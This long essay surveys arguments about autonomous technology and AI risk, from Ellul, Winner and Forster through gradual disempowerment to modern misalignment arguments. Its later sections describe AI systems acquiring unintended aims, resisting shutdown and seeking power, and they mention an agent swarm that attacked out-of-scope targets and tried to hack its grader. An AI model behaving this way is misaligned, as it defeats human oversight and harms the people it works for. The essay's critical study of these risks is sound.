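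Dutch families faced a version of this problem when the tax office used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. Claimants without Dutch nationality received higher scores, and the officials checking the claims could not see why a family had scored highly. The model was only part of the trouble, since it was people who demanded full repayment, sometimes over small paperwork errors, and ignored the families' protests. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

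One advantage of a learned model over an official is that prejudice may be easier to find, provided that the agency lets outsiders look for it. An investigator can submit Maria's file to the model a thousand times with a different nationality or age and see whether the score changes, which is not possible with an official.

Lucien Kalfon, whose article in *Le Monde* supplied the activists' warning from 1980, had already said that people who hide behind a machine's lack of responsibility are abandoning freedom. The obvious remedy is to hold the agency responsible for every decision and let an official overrule the model. The European Union's Court of Justice moved in this direction in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even when a bank employee signs the letter. But an official who wrongly overrules the model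 will have to explain himself, while one who follows it usually won't, so Maria will probably meet an official who follows it.

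## Technology that no one steers, and people who cannot do without it

Some writers argue that technology is autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own logic and people adapt to it, so nobody rules, not even the experts. Critics of technocracy, by contrast, can point to the people they want to restrain. An official who goes along with a model's score, for example, is still carrying out somebody's decision, because an agency chose the model and a minister answers for the agency.

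A town can come to depend on cars through its residents' free choices, without any engineer imposing it or the town voting for it. A family buys a car because it saves them an hour a day. When enough families have done the same, a supermarket opens on the ring road. The shops in the centre close, and the bus company, short of passengers, cuts its routes. Thirty years later, a woman who used to be able to walk to the shops, and would still rather walk, has to buy a car to get her groceries.

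Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) studies this complaint as a tradition in political thought. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he turns from the question "Who governs?" to "What governs?", asking whether an advanced society works under constraints that stay the same whoever holds office. In the town with the cars, the constraints mostly do stay the same, because a mayor who hates traffic still has to keep the roads open for the lorries that bring the food.

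### Ellul's technique

Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and Protestant theologian who taught at Bordeaux, gave the complaint its most systematic form in *La Technique* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method, in any field, that people have worked out rationally and that is the most efficient available for its time. The term covers lathes, but also filing systems, athletes' training schedules and propaganda campaigns.

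Ellul held that the choice between methods becomes automatic once people can measure results. They no more choose between two methods, he said, than they choose whether four is greater than three. A surgeon who knows that one operation saves nine patients in ten and another saves five has nothing to deliberate about. A factory owner who keeps a slower process because he is fond of it will lose customers to competitors who use the faster one.

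Ellul also held that technique grows by itself, which he called self-augmentation. Nobody has to plan the growth, because thousands of people make small improvements as they work, and an improvement in one field proves useful in others. Techniques also create problems that seem to call for more technique. Cars cause traffic jams, so cities install traffic lights, and then computers to time the lights. He concluded that the growth speeds up and does not reverse.

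By autonomy he meant that technique escapes judgement by any standard but its own, whether the other standard comes from morality, politics or religion. One of his examples was the police. If they want to be sure of catching criminals, they have to keep an eye on everybody, since anyone may turn out to be one. As their methods improve, the watching becomes more complete, and this takes no tyrant, only officers who want to do their job well. (In 1954 a police record was usually a piece of card in a drawer.)

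The surgeon's choice is automatic only because everyone in the operating theatre agrees on the goal. A family cooking dinner may have several goals. A microwave is fastest, a slow oven makes the meal taste better, and a frying pan lets the children help, so the family can't say which method is most efficient until they decide what matters to them. Ellul could answer that modern societies have in practice settled on a few goals, chiefly output, speed and power, and judge everything by them. If so, the problem lies in those goals, and people have changed their goals before.

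Ellul denied that he was a fatalist, though readers often take him for one. In a foreword for American readers, he wrote that the tendencies he described would become inevitable only if people gave up resisting them. In the 1970s he helped lead a campaign against the French government's plans to develop the coast of Aquitaine for tourism, which suggests he thought resistance could make a difference.

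### Winner on ends that shrink to fit the means

Winner calls the idea of self-directing technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks why so many intelligent people have held it. His list runs from Thomas Carlyle and Henry Thoreau to Kurt Vonnegut. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also thought the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control, and he explained how this could happen without machines having a will. Nations that adopted science and industry grew strong, so others had to adopt them too, whatever their traditions. Japan, for example, had kept most foreigners out for over two centuries when American steam warships appeared in 1853. Within sixty years it had railways, steelworks and a modern navy.

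Some people find it convenient to say that no one steers technology. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse but is struck by how willingly the public accepted it. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons makes it harder to do anything about those weapons. Similarly, Slaughter (2024) says in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* that Silicon Valley's rise was "never inevitable", but that a vast marketing industry helped to make it look that way.

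Winner grants that such criticisms make a good deal of sense, and his own version of the idea is more modest than its name suggests. He thinks people do control technology, but not in the way we expect. We expect people to decide what they want, choose a tool, use it, and judge the result by what they wanted. In a large technical system, hardly anyone does all of this. An engineer designs one part, a worker keeps another running, and a customer sees only the product and had no say in what the system was for.

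His main addition to Ellul is reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to match the available means. One example is speed-reading, which was popular at the time. People read for pleasure, for insight, or to have something to think about on a walk. A speed-reading course trains them for words per minute and comprehension, so they come to see a faster reader as a better one. School tests can have the same effect. Schools test spelling and sums because these are easy to mark, then spend more time on what they test. Eventually parents take "a good school" to mean one with high scores, though nobody decided that scores were the purpose of education.

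Winner noticed the same change in political speech. In the 1930s, American public figures who discussed hunger and unemployment tended to talk about society's obligations to people in need. By the 1970s, he says, they talked about a malfunctioning mechanism that needed new "incentive structures".

Anyone can check for reverse adaptation case by case, and it involves no mysterious force. It is unclear how common it is, because Winner gives examples but no counts, and people often resist it. Speed-reading went out of fashion, for example, and many parents campaign against the tests. The wider claim that technology as a whole is out of control depends on what technology includes. Winner notes that a 1909 dictionary defined technology as the science of the industrial arts, while its 1961 successor included all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. He accepts Ellul's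 broader usage, which includes methods of every kind. But if technology includes every method and organisation, the claim that it is out of control is hard to distinguish from the claim that society is out of control.

### Forster's Machine and the drift into dependence

People who dislike where a technology is taking them can give it up, but only if they can still manage without it. Butler warned in 1863 that people were growing more subservient to their machines, and E. M. Forster wrote a story about what happens when people can no longer live without them.

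In "The Machine Stops" (1909), Vashti lives alone in a small underground room shaped like the cell of a bee. Buttons bring her food, music, a bath and a bed, and she lectures to people she never meets. Her son Kuno, on the other side of the world, begs her to visit him in person, and then tells her that he has climbed to the surface without permission. She is horrified. Some years later, small things start to go wrong. There are gasps in the music, the bathwater smells, and the beds fail to appear. People complain for a while and then get used to it. When the Machine stops altogether, they die in their tunnels.

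Forster's Machine fails because people have lost the knowledge to repair it, not because it rebels. Each knows his own duties, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The story also contains a case of reverse adaptation, nearly seventy years before Winner's book, when Forster writes that progress "had come to mean the progress of the Machine".

Real systems do break down like this, but usually for hours or days. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most had it back within two days, because the power companies employed people who knew how to restore it. Forster's ending requires people to forget how a system works as well as depend on it, and a society that depends heavily on a system normally employs people who understand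 it.

Forster says little about how people got into this position. Theodore Kaczynski made an argument about that in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). He murdered three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and got the text into a newspaper by offering to stop the attacks if it was printed.

The argument, which the computer scientist Bill Joy later quoted, is that people would gradually become dependent on machines, without choosing to hand over all their power and without machines having to seize it. As society becomes more complicated and machines more capable, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for people to make. People could still switch the machines off, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

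This argument is hard to dismiss, because each step benefits the people who take it. Its weak point is the word "better", because people who hand over a decision to get better results must have some way of telling good results from bad ones. As long as they keep that ability, they can take decisions back one at a time without switching everything off. Airlines do something like this, leaving most of the flying to autopilots but still training pilots to fly by hand. The skill does fade, though. In 2013 the American aviation regulator found that errors in manual flying had increased and urged airlines to let pilots practise it more.

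Winner suggested a similar exercise for whole societies, which could deliberately disconnect a technical system for a time and see what people were unable to do without it. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, though he wanted to learn from the system's absence and did not propose smashing anything.

### Institutions that no longer need people

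Forster's Machine serves people until it breaks. Kulveit and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which everything keeps working but serves people less and less.

They start from the idea that people keep large institutions on their side in two ways. People do this explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it implicitly because institutions depend on their work, a dependence that is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Terrible regimes have ignored people's needs for a time, but they still relied on people, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

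Earlier machines did not end this dependence. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do, and workers who lost one task moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over those other tasks as well. In their simplified model, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so people who waited for falling pay as a warning would get it late. Training might decline even earlier, because few people will study for seven years for a job they expect a machine to do in five. As fewer people train, employers have more reason to buy the machine.

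The argument runs in parallel for the economy, the state and culture:

| | What people supply now | What they gain from being needed | What could follow if AI supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and the spending it pays for | Wages, and goods that suit them | Production turns towards what AI systems use |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Schools, political rights, and officials who can refuse an order | Ignoring citizens costs a government little |
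| Culture | Minds to carry ideas and pass them on | Some limit on how harmful a lasting idea can be | Ideas that harm people can spread without them |

The claim about states has some historical support. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive partly because they needed money and soldiers from their subjects. Kulveit and colleagues add the example of rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

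Norway is an obvious difficulty for this account, because it has drawn a huge income from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions could survive if the state no longer needed people at all.

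The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a creed that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems might keep such a creed going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues offer Sydney as an early hint of this. Sydney was an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's system. But Sydney did little damage, and people did much of the spreading because they found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

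Losses in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could pay everyone an income. That would meet their basic needs, but citizens who once funded the government would now depend on its payments. The government would gain this power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and public persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

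Kulveit and colleagues also use this point to answer the objection that people would notice and stop it. People might well notice, but they would have to act through votes, money and public argument, all of which would be losing influence.

Pensioners show that people can keep power when nobody needs their labour. Most do no paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments in rich democracies work hard to please them because they vote. The vote may protect them less than it seems to, since pensioners also have working children who expect to grow old, and soldiers and police have parents. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, they could rely only on the vote and on whoever or whatever enforced the result.

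### What the older critics could take for granted

In the preface to *Autonomous Technology*, Winner recalls a speech he heard as a student at Berkeley in December 1964. The student activist Mario Savio told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears and warn the owners that unless people were free, "the machine will be prevented from working at all". The threat was real because a university cannot run without students and staff.

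Ellul's technological society also needed people to run it. He wrote at length about the techniques for keeping them fit for it, from vocational guidance to propaganda and mass entertainment, and these would be unnecessary if people were not needed. In Marcuse's account, the contented workers still ran the refinery. Winner's citizens have come to want only what suits the system, but they operate it and could in principle refuse.

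Kulveit and colleagues add the concern that AI could replace human participation itself. A strike has no effect on a firm that employs nobody, and a government whose AI systems do its policing need not worry that officers will side with protesters. The older critics feared that people would not want to stop the machine, but on this account people might want to stop it and be unable to, because it could run without them.

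The idea of such a substitute predates 2025. Kaczynski's text had already considered what a small elite might do with everyone else once it no longer needed their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further by explaining why institutions came to treat people tolerably and how that reason could weaken in several places at once. But the driving force it describes is old. Firms and states hand work to AI because their rivals do, much as the nations in Heisenberg's account took up science and industry.

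### Does technology have a logic of its own?

Most historians and sociologists of technology say that technology does not steer itself. David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), studied how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. In another, called numerical control, engineers wrote the instructions in an office. Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the air force paid for it and because managers wanted to take control of production from the machinists. If he is right, people with power picked the method that suited them and could then present it as progress.

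*Why do we need social singularity?* applies this tradition to gradual disempowerment. Strong technological determinism holds that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. The weak form allows society some influence but still treats technology as the main force. The article argues that Kulveit and colleagues hold the weak form, even though they write about economies and states. It objects that all their feedback loops make matters worse and none slows the process down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which, it argues, is not how people have behaved in the past.

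The article instead uses an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends partly on what they expect to find there. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform everything might strike, demand a ban, or fight over who will own it, well before it can do what they expect. The article calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

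The protest against the nuclear power station at Wyhl shows that opposition can keep a technology out. Germany later closed its last reactors, in 2023, and competition did not force it back to nuclear power, even though France, across the Rhine, still runs more than fifty reactors.

But the image of a door fits one person making one choice better than it fits a hundred firms, each of which gains by going through first and loses by staying behind. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited determinism on these grounds in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Where military or economic competition is fierce, societies that decline a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so people's wishes may have little effect on the long-run pattern. Germany could give up nuclear reactors because it had coal, gas and wind, but a firm whose rivals use cheap AI labour may have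 no comparable alternative.

This keeps part of Ellul's conclusion without his claim that technique follows its own laws. It also changes the remedy, because if competition drives adoption, rivals can slow it by agreeing on a limit, though each will have a reason to cheat. Kulveit and colleagues do mention strikes, boycotts and regulation as ways people can resist, but their case would be stronger if they had estimated how much these could achieve before they stopped working.

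### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that it will change society over decades, and that institutions will do much to shape the result. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

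"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it, each of which takes time. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

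Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further in risky work. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after the diagnosis.

Figures from 2024 are a poor guide to how much people use AI now. More importantly, slow adoption is evidence against a sudden break, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no sudden jump in ability. It could be gradual, just as the town took thirty years to become unliveable without a car.

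Narayanan and Kapoor answer them directly in another part of their argument. When machines took over manual labour, factory workers went on to monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will similarly consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them in check. They would rely on audits, alarms, automatic cut-outs and tight limits on what each system can access, rather than have a human approve every action, because someone with a thousand decisions to approve stops examining them. They think firms will mostly want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

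Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it, so firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, largely because they expect firms to do better with people in control. The history of self-driving cars supports their view. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

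Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces did not do the same for social media. A car crash can be traced to a time, a place and a manufacturer, but it is much harder to show that a particular feed made a teenager unhappy or a country angrier, so the companies faced few consequences. A gradual loss of influence is far more like the harm from social media than like a car crash. If citizens slowly came to matter less to their government, they could not name the day it happened or the product at fault, and no firm would lose sales over it.

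Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic decline among the likely effects of normal AI, and blame people and organisations that use it for their own ends. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, partly because they think AI will rarely be much better than people who have AI to help them. They predicted, for example, that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI out-argues champion debaters, which weakens that broader view. It does not refute the specific prediction, because giving away a few more pence of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests.

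The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, as the reply's own author would. That may be right about some readers, but many things people would like to be true are true. The more important question is whether human control will still be worth paying for when the systems are much better than today's.

### Bottlenecks are often people

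*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places the rival views on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as regulation, professional rules and the habits of organisations.

Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" for the view that takes AI's power seriously but ignores the bottlenecks. On this view, superintelligence will sweep away everything in its path. They find it in many chief executives of AI companies and, to their surprise, in some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. People with the opposite view treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. They expect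 AI to keep improving quickly and think it could plausibly automate AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first open-ended tests. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

The account by Kulveit and colleagues is hard to place on this chart. They describe people losing influence over institutions without a superintelligence overpowering those institutions. Companies, ministries and courts adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and may look healthier than ever while this happens. Reforming an institution to use AI well might slow or speed up this loss of influence, depending on the reform.

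Medicine, which Kapoor and colleagues use as an example, shows why. AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents some of the testing from being done by computer simulation, a change that could help patients a great deal. But a trial is slow partly because volunteers have to consent, doctors have to watch over them, and a regulator has to be convinced. Each of these people can refuse, and by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, that power is part of what keeps medicine serving patients. A reform that let a regulator reach a sound judgement sooner would preserve that power, while one that replaced the regulator's judgement with a model's would remove some of it.

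Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could detect the difference across a whole economy: the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's role in the economy can grow for decades while people keep earning wages for directing it. A steep and lasting fall in labour's share of income, together with a rise in unsupervised spending by AI, would be strong evidence against their view.

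## Machines that pursue aims of their own

If people lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms and governments will have replaced them for ordinary reasons, and nothing has to be working against them. In the fear of misaligned AI, people face an opponent, a machine that is trying to bring something about and is better at getting past the people in its way than they are at stopping it. This fear also differs from the fear of Lewis's conditioners, because no dictator or planner has to want the outcome.

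A machine can "try" to do something without having feelings. Some people objected that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. The British mathematician I. J. Good answered in a 1962 essay that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. When a pilot turns, the missile turns after him, and it is just as dangerous to him whether or not it has feelings. In this sense, a machine has an aim if it keeps steering towards some result when circumstances change. Engineers chose the missile's target, but the fear is of a machine with an aim that people didn't mean it to have. Writers since 1863 have disagreed about how such a machine could arise and why it would win.

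### Butler's machines do not rebel

The usual starting point is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Samuel Butler, then a 27-year-old sheep farmer, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He compared the simple lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest ship of the day, and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He called them a new kingdom of life and said people were creating their own successors.

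Butler argued that machines evolve, with people doing the selecting. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People keep the machines that serve them best and scrap the others, much as a farmer chooses which sheep to breed from, so machines grow stronger by being useful. Butler expected them to treat us as kindly as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to feed, mend and reproduce them. He added that our taste for meat has made farm animals happier, which suggests that the reassurance shouldn't be taken at face value. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

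Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that destroyed most of its machinery after being persuaded by a treatise, which fills several chapters. In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer says that he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He also refuses to rely on "the moral sense of any machine", which is as close as Butler comes to the present worry. In a later chapter, *The Machines*, the writer describes people who are content to let machines rule. They say that our bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", that the desires of people and machines will never differ enough to cause a fight, and that most people will accept the arrangement if it brings cheaper food and clothing. The writer wants nothing to do with such people, but he too expects machines to supersede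 us gradually unless we stop them.

Critch and Russell begin their history of AI risk with Butler, who predicted that machines would end up supreme. But he thought this would happen because people would slowly grow more dependent on machines, which in his account have needs but make no plans.

In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace the idea of self-reproducing, evolving machines from the 1840s to the 1950s, and conclude that today's debates continue a conversation more than 150 years old. Their unexpected sources include Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, who marvelled at "machines making machines" in an 1844 novel, and George Eliot, who wrote in 1879 about machines that would leave people unemployed and feeble.

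The design that most resembles modern AI came from Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, who described it to a Cambridge debating club around 1867. The machine's brain consisted of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved together, the band between them tightened, so the machine would learn to associate one thing with another. It would also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. If it built others like itself, with small variations, those best at finding fuel would last longest. Its habits would come from experience and not from its maker, which is roughly true of a trained model. But Marshall meant to explain how minds might work, not to warn anyone, and hardly anybody saw the paper before it was published in 1994.

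### Revolt in Čapek, superior ability in Turing

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, gave English the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of living material and leaves out feelings as superfluous. Helena Glory, who heads a humanitarian league, wants the robots to be more like people, so the factory's chief physiologist secretly changes the formula over the next ten years. He makes only a few hundred robots partly human, but these lead the rest in a worldwide revolt, which succeeds easily because people have been using robots as soldiers.

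This is a full revolt, with the motives of a human slave rising. The robots despise their masters because someone has given them the capacity to despise. A robot without feelings would therefore have been safe, which is nearly the opposite of what people now fear. Čapek did see, as Butler had not, that people might hand over the weapons before there was any quarrel. According to Taylor and Dorin, he was also the only writer in their survey who seriously considered whether people could control how machines reproduce. When the robots surround the factory, the humans have only the written formula to bargain with, and without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors.

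Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, raised the subject in two BBC radio talks in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both. In one, Turing asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He said we might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but we would still feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. In the other talk, he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes.

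Turing's reference to *Erewhon* makes his view look closer to Samuel Butler's than it is. In *Erewhon*, machines gain power over thousands of years because of what people choose to buy. Turing's machines overtake us because they learn quickly and never die. He replaced evolution with superior ability, but he did not explain why ability should lead to control. Able civil servants have served less able ministers for centuries without overthrowing them, and a machine more able than us might serve us in the same way.

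Gonçalves reads Turing's talks as satire with a serious point, aimed especially at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing did think such machines were possible, but he hoped they would spread power more widely, because he imagined individuals educating them rather than large corporations. If Gonçalves is right, Turing was at least partly teasing in a sentence that now appears in many histories of AI risk.

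### Wiener and the purpose we did not mean

In 1950, Norbert Wiener dismissed the idea of a machine rebellion because machines were too crude. He changed his mind once programs began to learn. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses an IBM program that played draughts (checkers). The program weighted factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer.

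Wiener argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put in. He thought the brain was still much better than machines at the higher kinds of reasoning. His argument depends instead on how fast machines act and how people word their instructions.

People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it has finished its work. An off switch does not solve this problem, because people might not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but fall over because they receive no signals about where their limbs are.

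Wording matters because machines take instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight nuclear war by playing war games. It would pursue whatever the rules of the game counted as victory, and might win by those rules while destroying the country it was defending. He concluded that if we cannot interrupt a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is what we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

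The machine does exactly what someone told it to do, without evolving or revolting, and it needs to be faster than people but not more intelligent. The argument is strongest where an action is both fast and irreversible, which in 1960 mainly meant nuclear war. The bottle factory is a poor example because most owners would check the warehouse within six months.

Wiener also made an argument that does not fit well with this one. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that the two do not go together. His example was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his Roman master. But the Greek already had wishes of his own when he was enslaved, and Wiener did not say how a machine would come to have any.

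### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the main part of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

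Samuel knew his program far better than Wiener did, and he was right about it. It had learned how to win at draughts, but Samuel had set winning as its goal. His reply still misses Wiener's main argument, which does not require the machine to have a will, since the bottles pile up because the factory does what it was programmed to do. His mention of subsidiary intentions also concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because one of them might horrify the programmer, much as the father in the story was horrified by how his wish for money came true.

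*Erewhon* had already considered the choice between magic and mechanism. Butler's fictional writer answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own by asking what does. He argues that an engine driver can stop the train whenever he likes, but wants to stop only where his employers have told him to or when something blocks the line. Without food or warmth he would stop working, just as the engine would without coal. Butler's writer cheerfully accepts that people are mechanical, an idea Samuel had offered as an absurdity. Anyone who thinks, as Carlsmith does, that a choice can be free even though it has causes can take a middle position. They can believe that people have wills and that a machine might one day have something similar, without believing in magic.

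Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) declared that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) admitted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener had thought possible, but accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He much preferred what Wiener had written in 1952, that machines threatened us only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

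Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took Wiener's side in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), calling Wiener's article "remarkably prescient". Teams of programmers had spent years patching together the Pentagon's war games and the systems that chose targets in Vietnam. By the time the military used these systems, most of the programmers had left, nobody understood the whole, and any large change was likely to break it. Weizenbaum said that such systems had "no authors". He was worried about decisions for which no one was responsible, not about machines with aims, but he had found a gap in Samuel's reply, because even a program written by hand can stay in use after the people whose intentions it could be said to carry out have left.

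### Good's explosion

Good (1959), who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow in which machines suddenly gained superior ability. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists both the explosion and the need for suitable goals under 1959, before Wiener's article appeared.

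Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), states the reasoning in a few lines. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Writers often quote his remark that it would be the last invention people need ever make. As Gizmodo points out, they usually cut his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was more hopeful in 1965 than his reputation suggests, but in a 1998 note, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his 1965 claim should be "extinction".

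Good's condition is odd because we would be asking the machine how to control it, and could trust the answer only if we already had some control. Even if a machine can improve on its designer, an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and Good did not show that this would happen.

Pulp magazines had printed the basic idea a generation earlier. Taylor and Dorin describe John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which intelligent machines design a better machine to fight off an alien invasion, and that machine designs an even better one. In 2018 they knew of no serious scientific research on machines that design themselves. AI now does a growing share of building its successors, so the loop Good described is no longer hypothetical, though this does not mean it will accelerate out of control.

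### The argument today

Two books give the best-known versions of the present argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

Russell builds on Wiener. Engineers usually design a machine to achieve a given objective as well as possible. But people can't list everything they care about, so a very capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out, as King Midas lost his food and his daughter to his wish for gold. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has made a mistake.

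Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation is worse, because nobody gives a modern AI system its objective in the first place. The combined argument goes as follows:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's aims. The system acquires them in training.
2. Training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend.
3. Most aims give a capable system reasons to keep power and to resist anyone who might stop it.
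4. A system far more capable than people would succeed.

The last premise is Turing's, and Good's intelligence explosion is one way it could come true quickly. The other three explain why capable machines would try to take control, which Turing did not. If all four are true, people will permanently lose control to a system with the wrong aims. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that everyone would then die because the machine would have other uses for the planet, not because it would hate us.

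Developers can read the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network, but they do not know what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow such systems more than they build them, and Pope Leo has since made the same point. If training has made a system good at long, difficult tasks, the system must have acquired something that keeps it working toward a result when it meets an obstacle. This works like an aim, even though nobody wrote it.

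Sceptics can reply that there may be no lasting aim to worry about. A language model will write as a saint or a villain on request, and what looks like a desire may belong to a character it learned from human writing. Taking over the world would require a purpose that persists. This is a good reply about chatbots, but it is less convincing about agents that developers train to work towards a goal for days, such as the swarm that attacked targets outside its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Even in that case, nobody has shown that the aim lasted beyond the task.

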